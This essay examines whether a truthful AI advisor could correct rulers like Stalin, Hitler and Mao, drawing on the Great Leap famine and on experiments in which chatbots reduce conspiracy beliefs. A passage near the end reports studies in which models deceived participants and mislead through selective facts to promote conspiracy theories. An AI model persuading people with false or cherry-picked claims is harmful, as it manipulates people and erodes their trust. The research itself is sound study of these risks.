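Nazi Germany had its own campaign against modern physics. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, rejected relativity as "Jewish physics" and wanted an "Aryan" physics in its place. In 1937 an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, a "white Jew" because he defended Einstein's theory. Heisenberg appealed to Himmler, who had him investigated for a year and then cleared him. Himmler advised him to keep the results of research separate from the people who produced them, so Heisenberg could teach relativity as long as he did not praise Einstein.

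The historian Mark Walker and others doubt that the Nazis failed to build an atomic bomb because they rejected the physics behind it. By 1940 Lenard and Stark's supporters had lost most of their influence, and the physicists in the German uranium project used relativity and quantum mechanics freely. In early 1942 the army judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never attempted anything like the American effort, which cost about two billion dollars. Some historians put more weight on ordinary scientific mistakes unrelated to race, such as a measurement that wrongly ruled out the available graphite for use in a reactor.

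The Nazis' beliefs about Jews hurt them more than their beliefs about physics did. From 1933 they drove Jewish scientists out of the universities. Two of the exiles, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Britain in 1940 that an atomic bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. Another, Hans Bethe, later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bomb. But Germany surrendered before the first American bomb was ready, so the loss of these scientists did not decide the war.

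The invasion of the Soviet Union is better evidence that false beliefs harm the fanatics who hold them. Hitler expected a quick collapse, partly because he thought that Slavs were inferior and that Jews ran the Soviet state. He was wrong, and the mistake helped destroy his regime. But many British and American officers, who did not share his racial theory, also predicted a quick German victory. By the time the war showed that Hitler's theory about the Slavs was false, his forces had killed millions of them.

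### One advisor for both subjects

Stalin could have the geneticist Vavilov arrested and still rely on the physicist Kurchatov. A ruler who consulted a single AI about both reactors and heredity could not so easily reject one expert and keep the other. If the AI had been right about the reactor, he might trust it somewhat more when it contradicted him about wheat.

Soviet physicists tried to use this kind of credibility to help biologists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including Landau and leaders of the nuclear weapons program, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of his academy, and within two years physics institutes had opened genetics laboratories. But even the physicists who had developed the hydrogen bomb could not persuade Khrushchev that Lysenko was wrong about plants. Khrushchev kept him as a personal advisor on agriculture,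 and criticizing him remained dangerous until 1964.

A ruler who controls his AI could ignore its advice on heredity even more easily than Khrushchev ignored the physicists, because he could retrain it on that one subject and still use its reactor designs. If the AI had also replaced his physicists, nobody of their standing would be left to write him a letter of protest.

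## Mao's Great Leap Forward: a promised utopia and an advisor who told the truth

In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, China's defense minister and one of its most famous generals, wrote to Mao Zedong to protest the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to bring China to communism. Most of Peng's facts were right, and Mao already knew many of them. By September Peng had lost his post and Mao was pushing the campaign again, during what was probably the deadliest famine in history.

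### The prediction

In November 1957, after Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in fifteen years, Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in the same time. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, think this is when he lost patience with colleagues who wanted slower growth. Mao's forecast was quite good for steel, since China passed Britain in the mid-1970s, only a few years late. But during 1958 he kept shortening the timetable, and he raised that year's steel target to 10.7 million tons, double China's 1957 output. In August the party's leaders resolved that communism in China was "no longer a remote future event". They hoped to reach it before the Soviet Union did, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*.

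The timetable depended on a factual premise, which Joffe (1975) describes in *Between Two Plenums* as the belief that people with the right motivation and organization could overcome almost any material obstacle. The party had won the civil war that way, and its leaders expected the same methods to work for steel and grain. Anyone who believed this could take workers off the land and still expect more food. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron in small local furnaces. An advisor could easily have tested the premise by weighing the grain from a few fields.

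### How the harvest doubled on paper

On June 8, 1958, officials of a commune in Henan province reported a wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Lysenko had promised Stalin the same yield from branching wheat. Other communes soon reported higher yields, and people called these announcements "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By September, officials in Guangdong were reporting 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or 45 kilograms of grain on every square meter.

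Officials had good reasons to lie. Earlier that year Mao had forced Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, and Chen Yun, the chief economic planner, to confess that they had been too cautious. Henan's party leader lost his job for the same fault, while Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, the enthusiastic party chief of Shanghai. Leaders in Beijing also had few ways to check what they heard. The party had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the claimed records as news, and local officials staged tours for visiting leaders. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list exaggerated their 1958 harvests. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13 percent, and Shandong exaggerated by 308 percent.

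The leaders knew that officials were exaggerating, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, allowed for inflated reports and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The real figure was about 200 million. *The Great Famine* recounts that the Central Committee announced 375 million in December, twice the 1957 harvest. *Hyping The Numbers* (2005) quotes a leader who marveled that fields which had yielded one or two hundred jin for thousands of years now yielded tens of thousands. When he asked whether this wasn't strange, nobody dared to answer.

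Mao and his colleagues began to worry about having too much grain. Mao proposed planting less, and in 1959 the area sown with grain fell by about 10 percent. In August 1959 the party cut its figure for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tons, which was still 50 million too high. It later announced 270 million for 1959, but farmers had harvested about 170 million.

### What happened at Lushan

Peng had visited his home district in Hunan in late 1958 and seen that the reported yields were false. The following July the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, recalled in *No Dissent* (1999) that the mood was cheerful at first and that he expected the leadership to correct the radical policies.

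On July 14 Peng wrote privately to Mao. He began with the campaign's achievements. Then he wrote that the small furnaces had wasted labor and materials, though they had also brought gains. He added that officials everywhere had exaggerated and that "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" had made the party think it could enter communism in one step, but he did not mention famine.

Mao already knew of worse problems than Peng's letter described. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) shows that in late autumn 1958 Mao had condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He identified officials' fear of being called rightists by their superiors as a major cause. In the spring of 1959 he had made communes return property they had seized from villagers.

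Mao had Peng's letter copied and handed to the other leaders, and on July 23 he answered it. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), he called the steel campaign "a great catastrophe", took the main responsibility for it, and said that he understood nothing about industrial planning. He conceded much of what Peng had written, but he also complained that some people put the word "gain" after the word "loss", and he told the meeting to notice "on whose side they stand" when critics spoke. He said he had learned to listen to unpleasant things for a week or two "and then counter-attack". His critics, he said, were not yet rightists but were only thirty kilometers away. He also said that if newspapers printed one mistake by each of China's roughly 700,000 production brigades, the state would collapse, and he would go to the countryside and raise a new army.

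In August the Central Committee condemned Peng and three others as an "anti-Party clique". Peng recanted and thanked Mao for his "patience in educating and helping me" in a letter printed with Mao's *Selected Works*. The party then punished more than three million members and officials as "right opportunists". Local officials saw what had happened to Peng and went on reporting high yields. The state collected more grain in 1959 than in 1958, even though the harvest was 15 percent smaller.

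### The famine and the retreat

The figures below come mostly from Fan and colleagues. They count as famine deaths those above the average death rate of 1955–1957.

| | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest the party announced (million tons) | 375 | 270 | none |
| Actual harvest (million tons) | 200 | 170 | about 143 |
| Net grain exports (million tons) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Famine deaths (millions) | under 1 | 4.1 | 10.1 |

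The grain that China exported in 1959 would have fed about 20 million people at a bare ration of 200 kilograms a year. Another two million deaths in 1961 bring the total to roughly 17 million, near the low end of the published estimates. Fan and colleagues cite a range of 16 to 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the number at 45 million or more, and a few estimates reach 55 million. Researchers disagree about how many deaths officials failed to register and how many people would have died in normal years.

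In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders tried to stop refugees from leaving. Mao received a frank report about it in October 1960. James C. Scott, reviewing *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books, writes that investigators went out to the provinces within a month. Mao also asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, apparently because he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him. In 1961 the government imported 5.8 million tons of grain, up from 66,000 tons the year before. It also took less grain from the peasants and sent millions of new city workers back to the countryside.

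Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, discussed Peng's case before about seven thousand officials in January 1962. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990) translates the passage, which the party left out of Liu's selected works. Liu said that quite a few things in Peng's letter were "factually correct", but that the campaign against him was "entirely necessary" because Peng had led a faction and plotted with foreigners. Liu added that other people who had said the same things about the furnaces and the communes had every right to do so. Mao interrupted to agree that those people "had no foreign connections". Schoenhals and Stone find little evidence for either charge against Peng.

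The retreat was only partial. In autumn 1962 Mao stopped local experiments with family farming and refused to clear Peng, and the communes lasted until the early 1980s. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, Red Guards beat Peng severely. He died in custody in 1974, as Liu had in 1969.

### Did Mao know?

Fan and colleagues think Mao did not know how bad the famine was until late 1960. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 provinces with worse famine were selling back more, but Beijing did not start requiring less grain from them until 1961. The researchers infer from this delay that provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing did not.

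This inference assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known, which is the point in dispute. Bernstein concludes that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned in 1958 because he wanted to reach extreme goals. Dikötter goes further, writing in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. He quotes Mao telling a secret meeting in March 1959 that it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat. Other historians, such as Anthony Garnaut, read this as a metaphor, because Mao was discussing whether to cancel about half of the country's big industrial projects.

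Mao probably knew in 1959 that people were starving, but not that millions would die. Fan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a few local officials reported shortages that year. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that they had. In fact, the famine in those places had become worse. Mao could have discovered this, but he had just shown the whole party that he punished people who brought him such news.

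### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A dictator stays in power partly by making people afraid, but frightened people hide what they think, so he cannot tell who really supports him. As his power over them grows, he can trust what they tell him less. Wintrobe was writing mainly about political support, but the same reasoning applies to harvests and anything else a subordinate might be punished for reporting.

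A ruler can't correct for his officials' lies by discounting every report equally if some officials lie much more than others and he doesn't know which ones. Halving the reports would work if every official reported twice his real harvest. But if Mao had halved the reports for 1958, he would have thought that Shandong had twice as much grain as it really had, and that Jilin had little more than half as much as it really had.

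Mao could still learn a lot from bad news. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a bad harvest, and officials report success 99 percent of the time when the harvest is good and 90 percent of the time when it is bad. A report of success then lowers his estimate only to about 19 percent. A warning raises it to 71 percent, because officials rarely risk giving a false one. By this reasoning, Peng's letter was among the best evidence Mao received all year. Mao avoided that conclusion by attributing the letter to Peng's desire for power.

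An AI could remove part of the dilemma because it has no career to protect and could compare the reported harvests with satellite images, rail freight and death registers. It would have rejected the claim of 45 kilograms of rice per square meter. Some of the true figures existed in 1958. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders but keep the genuine numbers in case Beijing asked for them. An AI with access to those files could have added them up in seconds. An AI that had seen only the official reports and the newspapers would have been as wrong as Tan Zhenlin.

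The engineers who maintain the AI have careers to protect, though, so some of the officials' fear would pass to them. A ruler who dislikes an answer can tell them to retrain the system or switch it off, which would be easier than purging a minister. Mao had to spend weeks turning the party's leaders against a war hero, and he threatened to start a civil war if he lost. Nobody needs to denounce a language model before changing it, and most officials would never learn that it had once given a different answer. A ruler who wanted the truth might keep an accurate version for himself, as some governments keep frank reports for their leaders.

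### Would a computer have told Mao the truth?

In an online discussion about what rulers might do with powerful AI, one commenter was fairly hopeful about how Mao would have used it. The commenter argued that Mao caused millions of deaths through policies he thought would improve people's lives, and that it is hard to imagine a computer agreeing that peasants could live on 500 calories a day unless its user was trying to get a wrong answer. Another commenter replied that hunger was part of the plan, because communist rulers saw independent peasants as a threat and were ready to starve them into submission.

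The hopeful view fits the autumn of 1958 well. Mao cut the sown area and exported grain because he believed in a harvest that did not exist. He did not value exporting grain for its own sake, and nothing in Marxism required him to believe that Shandong had quadrupled its yield. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors leave accidental famines out of their list of the worst atrocities, because unintended deaths reveal little about what a ruler wants for its own sake. Because nobody intends them, accidental famines are also the disasters a truthful advisor has the best chance of preventing.

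The commenter's argument is weaker by the time of Lushan, because Mao had already heard about the deaths and had himself called the steel campaign a catastrophe. When Peng said much the same, Mao asked whose side he was on. An AI giving Mao the same facts might have done somewhat better than Peng, since it commanded no troops and could not replace him. Mao had corrected some of the same mistakes that spring, when the corrections were his own idea. If the AI had spoken to him alone, he could have presented its advice as his own and lost nothing.

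But Liu's speech shows how easily a ruler can reject a fact because of its source. The most damaging charge against Peng was that he had foreign connections. An AI advisor built in America would have had them from the start, and Chinese engineers in 1959 would have hesitated to build one that disagreed with Mao after seeing what happened to Peng.

An advisor could have done a great deal of good without persuading Mao to give up communism, or even to admit that Peng was right. Mao changed course once he had the report on Xinyang, about fifteen months after Lushan. If an advisor had persuaded him to do so a year earlier, most of the ten million people who died in 1960 might have lived.

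### When the promised date arrives

When a ruler promises paradise by a certain date, people can check whether he kept the promise. Mao dealt with this problem in his speech at Lushan by saying that two five-year plans were too short for the transition to communism, and that it might take twenty, which is a hundred years. He pointed out that Marx had also been impatient, and had hoped every day for a European revolution that did not come in his lifetime.

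This longer timeline should have weakened the case for the Great Leap. People might accept three years of hunger if communism will follow in the fourth, but their hunger is much harder to justify if even their grandchildren will not live to see the result. Yet Mao revived the campaign within weeks of mentioning a century. Either he was not serious about the new date, or the date had never mattered much to his decision.

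The Soviet Communist Party set a date too, in a new program adopted in October 1961, which promised that the present generation of Soviet people would live under communism. The country was to overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and have the economic basis for communism by 1980, with free housing, public transport and meals at work. Industrial output had to grow sixfold in twenty years, or about 9.4 percent a year. In June 1962 the government raised the price of meat and butter, and soldiers shot dead more than twenty people during protests over food and wages in the city of Novocherkassk.

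After Khrushchev fell in 1964, his successors mostly stopped mentioning 1980 and announced instead that the country had reached "developed socialism", a long stage on the way to communism with no end date. People joked that the government had promised them communism in 1980 and given them the Olympic Games. In 1986 the party formally replaced the program with one that set no date for reaching communism. By then it had stayed in power for years after the deadline passed, and everyone could see the failure without an advisor pointing it out.

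*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a famous psychological account of what believers do in this situation. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on December 21, 1954, and a rescue by flying saucers. Neither came, but according to the book, the committed members became more convinced and began looking for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and friends for the prophecy could not bear to think it was false, so they looked for others who would agree with them.

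This story is largely wrong, which matters because a truthful advisor might make a fanatical ruler worse if believers usually reacted this way. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date and fell apart soon after it. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up. The researchers had also interfered. The group took Riecken for a spiritual authority, and on the night the prophecy failed, he first pressed members to admit the failure, then came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message explaining that the group's goodness had prevented the flood only after this announcement.

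Most later studies of other groups did not find what Festinger had reported. A Pentecostal group that expected a disaster did not start recruiting when the disaster did not happen, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies found that failed predictions hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and that a flawed study does not refute cognitive dissonance in general. An online commenter discussing *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* writes that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team is itself a good example of the effect it reported, since the researchers saw their prediction fail and then spread it around the world.

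Kelly and Gulyas could both be right, because they are talking about different beliefs. Martin stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens, much as Mao gave up his timetable without giving up communism. Evidence can lead people to abandon a dated prediction while barely weakening their belief in the doctrine behind it.

These studies are also a weak guide to governments, because Martin's followers could go home when the saucers failed to arrive. When starving Chinese peasants tried to leave, militiamen stopped most of them on the roads and beat them, as Scott recounts in the London Review of Books.

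## Experiments in which AI talks people out of conspiracy theories

Stalin could suspect the motives of the geneticists who contradicted him, and Mao could suspect those of his defense minister. An AI has no career to advance, and it can answer almost any reason a person gives for a belief. Since 2024 psychologists have tested whether these advantages are enough to change people's minds about conspiracy theories, which many psychologists considered nearly immune to evidence. Hitler's belief in a secret Jewish plot was also a conspiracy theory, so these experiments bear directly on the fourth link in the hopeful argument, that someone who hears the truth from an AI will believe it.

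### Eight minutes with an AI

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited Americans from online pools of people who answer surveys for pay. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who named no conspiracy theory, gave a rating below 50, or said the AI had misstated their view.

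The researchers randomly assigned about 60 percent of the participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. The other participants talked to the model about American health care, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The researchers needed this control group because people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has changed their minds. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, the participants rated their theory again.

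Belief fell by about 20 percent among people who had discussed their theory, and hardly at all in the control group. A 20 percent fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on the scale, so the average participant became less sure but still leaned toward the theory. In the first of the two experiments, the effect had not faded when the researchers contacted people again after ten days and after two months. People also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had not mentioned.

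The conversations reduced belief even among people with entrenched views. Belief fell less among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but it did fall. It also fell among people who believed nearly all of the 15 popular conspiracy theories on a questionnaire. However, the participants were survey respondents, and the researchers left open whether the method would work on someone who attends a conspiracy group's meetings.

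A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of drug experiments. The AI did not reduce their belief in it. This group was too small to prove much, but the result suggests that the AI persuaded people with good evidence and not just fluent arguments.

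There is less evidence that people acted differently afterwards. Participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory and to argue with people who believed it. The original analysis found no clear change in their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, though few had wanted to protest in the first place.

### The correction

In February 2026 the study won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, awarded by the publisher of *Science*. In June the journal warned readers about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers learned that other people had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers. They then found that their analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

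Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on September 29. After screening, the first experiment had 748 participants and the second had 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original article had reported 2,190 participants. In the corrected analysis, belief still fell by about 20 percent, and the effect remained two months later.

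The mistakes therefore affected who counted as a participant much more than what the study found. Replication by other researchers is a better reason to trust the result. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

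### Taking the conversation apart

A chatbot that argues with someone for eight minutes gives facts, but it is also polite, patient and wordy, and it may seem neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which of these features mattered by running eight versions of the conversation with 1,290 people, changing one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
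|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat of the original conversation) | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its answers as short as possible | 13.8 |
| They warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They left people's own evidence out of the sentence people rated | 13.3 |
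| They asked for the first rating before people gave their evidence | 10.3 |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI told stories, drew analogies and appealed to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think about the victims of September 11. It was as friendly as before, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

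The warning is the change most relevant to a ruler, who would probably know or suspect that his advisor disagreed with him. People who received the warning still moved by 9.1 points, which is not clearly less than the 10.9 points in the original version.

In a second experiment, 903 people talked to GPT-5.2, a newer model, or read a single message that it wrote for them. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and the message by 11.8, while belief in the control group fell by 1.4. So an advisor might achieve much of the effect of a conversation with one tailored memo. Even though the AI knew what people believed and why, only 23 percent of those who had leaned toward their theory at the start leaned against it after the full conversation.

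Costello and colleagues also checked whether the conversations failed with people likely to resist. They pooled this experiment with the two from 2024 and found that people with low trust in AI still moved about 11 points more than the control group. People who said that nearly everyone close to them shared the belief moved about 7 points. Those who thought the theory was very important to their worldview moved about 10, compared with 15 for everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance.

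These results are evidence against a view that Althaus and co-authors find plausible, that people hold misguided beliefs mainly because they want to. If that were the whole explanation, facts should have worked no better than sympathy. Many participants had apparently never heard a good answer to their particular reasons. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, notes that earlier research on corrections had to rely mostly on fixed texts, which cannot respond to what a particular reader believes.

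### Would a human expert have done as well?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All of them were talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of those told to expect an expert, 45 percent later described their partner in words that clearly meant a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The label made no difference to how much participants' beliefs changed. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percent, while other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by only 6 percent.

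Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI, not because of it. Either way, the chatbot's advantage is that it can draw on detailed information about thousands of theories, while a human debunker can prepare for only a few.

That advantage would have made little difference with Stalin. Correcting him about heredity did not require knowledge of thousands of theories, and the Soviet Union had some of the best geneticists in the world. Stalin rejected what they told him partly because of who they were, so an AI with the same facts would have helped only if he had trusted it more than he trusted them. An AI advisor is more useful to a ruler whose officials are ignorant, or too frightened to speak, as Mao's were about the harvest of 1958.

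### Theories that are a week old

The AI in these experiments could draw on decades of research into the Kennedy assassination or the moon landings. Rulers often have to decide what to believe long before such research exists. After a fire destroyed the German parliament building on the night of February 27, 1933, the Nazis blamed a communist plot and suspended civil liberties the next day.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people who held conspiracy theories about the first shooting and 1,042 who held them about the second. Some discussed their theory with an AI, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to the AI about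 something else.

The AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and by about 6 points compared with the list of facts. Almost nobody knew anything about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI rebutted fewer claims and spent more time urging caution and asking people what would count as evidence. On the night of the fire in Berlin, a truthful advisor could have done much the same by saying that the police had arrested one man and that nobody had yet shown he had accomplices.

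The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first shooting, police caught another armed man on Trump's property. People who had talked with the AI about the first attempt were less likely than the others to think that someone was hiding the truth about the second. But a month after the Kirk experiment, people who had discussed his murder with the AI were just as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about a shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan. They did score about 3 points lower on general questions, such as whether hidden groups control world events.

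In the Kirk experiment, the researchers also asked people whether they supported political violence. The conversation made no difference to their answers. Support was already low, at about 12 points out of 100, so it had little room to fall. The experiment therefore cannot show whether correcting a violent person's beliefs would make him less violent, which is what the fifth link in the hopeful argument requires.

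The claim that Democrats stole the 2020 American presidential election resembles a ruler's doctrine more than a theory about aliens does, because a political movement is built around it. For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud, and found that conversations with an AI reduced those beliefs. Conversations in the 2024 study had also reduced belief among people who named this theory. But *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland paper, reports little or no change after personalized rebuttals by an AI, and attributes this to mistrust, moral conviction and party loyalty. Its AI also strayed from its instructions and made claims it could not support, so the result may be due more to that chatbot's flaws than to the participants' resistance.

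### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

If facts persuade people, a truthful AI might have a natural advantage over a lying one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI that was allowed to lie to argue for or against it. Afterwards, they debriefed the people the AI had deceived and had it correct its false claims.

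The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference small enough to be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. In both experiments, people thought the AI that promoted the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the AI that argued against it. Arguments against the theory produced large changes more often, however. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for the theory.

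Next the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

Telling the AI to be accurate didn't completely stop it from misleading people. It could still pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them. A regime's AI could mislead people about an enemy's crimes in the same way, so an advisor can fail to be truthful without saying anything false.

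The last experiment compared four of the most advanced models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to argue for a conspiracy theory, and raised belief in it by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A company can therefore build a powerful model that resists an order to deceive.

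The lies were also easy to undo. In the first experiment, when the AI corrected its false claims, belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the AI made the correction within minutes and admitted the deception. A citizen who had learned the doctrine from a state chatbot would get no such correction without access to another source.

Two large studies examined AI persuasion in politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Special training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods worked, they also made the models less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), facts and evidence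 again persuaded people, but inaccurate claims did not make an AI more persuasive.

Both findings could be true if a model producing as many factual claims as possible runs out of true ones and starts using false ones. The false claims would then be a side effect of the effort to persuade, not the reason it worked. Either way, people in these conversations could rarely tell the true claims from the false ones. In *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), a Wall Street Journal interview, Rand warned that a model's makers might instruct it not to be accurate or neutral, and that chatbots also try to give answers users will like.

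The success of the debunking experiments therefore depends on the researchers' decision to have the AI argue against false theories. A ruler who controls an AI can instead use the same technique to convince doubters that his doctrine is true, and if he talks to the AI himself, it may make him more certain of it.

### If the ruler thinks the AI belongs to his enemies

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what happens when people have a reason to distrust the AI. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before discussing this view with ChatGPT, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the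 head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party.

This warning reduced the AI's effect by 28 percent. Of the people who had held their view strongly, 22 percent gave it up completely after reading the warning, compared with 34 percent of those who had not read it. People who read the warning kept listening, but they wrote more and argued more. They also became less willing to let politicians use AI for information about policy, so a rival could use the same suspicion to turn a ruler's supporters against his AI advisor.

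Almost three quarters of the effect survived, which is encouraging. But the warning was short and concerned an opposing party in a democracy. A ruler who thinks a hostile state built the AI to weaken him would have a much stronger reason to discount what it says.

Bayes' rule shows how much the suspicion could matter. In an example with invented numbers, a believer is 80 percent sure of his theory, or odds of 4 to 1, and an AI tells him it is false. He trusts the AI, and expects it to call a false theory false 90 percent of the time and a true one false only 10 percent of the time. Its answer is then nine times as probable if the theory is false, so his odds fall to 4 to 9 and his confidence to 31 percent.

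Suppose that a ruler is 99 percent sure that a minority is plotting against him. He thinks the AI is an enemy's tool that would deny the plot 95 percent of the time if there were none and 90 percent of the time if there were one. Its denial is therefore very weak evidence to him, and his confidence falls only from 99 percent to 98.9. In this example, his suspicion of the AI limits the drop more than his initial certainty does. If he trusted the AI as much as the first man did, his confidence would fall to about 92 percent. If the first man were as suspicious as the ruler, he would still be 79 percent sure.

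A denial can even make a suspicious ruler more certain. If he thinks an enemy would deny a real plot 95 percent of the time but an imaginary one only 80 percent of the time, the denial should raise his confidence slightly, to 99.2 percent. Hitler reasoned this way when he took a newspaper's complaints about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* as proof that the text was genuine.

The AI can get around this problem by giving the ruler evidence that he can check for himself, as Philip Graves did when he showed readers of *The Times* the copied passages in the *Protocols* beside their source. Suppose the ruler checks a piece of evidence that is 50 times as probable if there is no plot as if there is one. His confidence in the plot falls from 99 percent to 66 percent, even if he thinks the AI is lying about everything else. This may partly explain why facts worked so much better than friendliness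 in *Just the Facts*. But most evidence about a secret plot comes from documents and witnesses that a suspicious man can also call fake.

No evidence can move a believer who is exactly 100 percent certain, but the experiments suggest that fewer people are that certain than claim to be. The participants who were surest of their theories also lowered their ratings after talking to the AI. Many of them had initially set the rating slider to 100, by which they evidently meant that they were very sure.

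### How a ruler differs from a survey participant

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for finishing the survey, though they did not know when they signed up that it concerned conspiracy theories. The researchers decided that the AI would talk about the theory. Even so, more than 40 percent of people in the study by Boissin and colleagues dropped out before the end. A ruler can change the subject whenever he likes, and nobody pays him to listen to opposing arguments. In their 2024 article, Costello and colleagues doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

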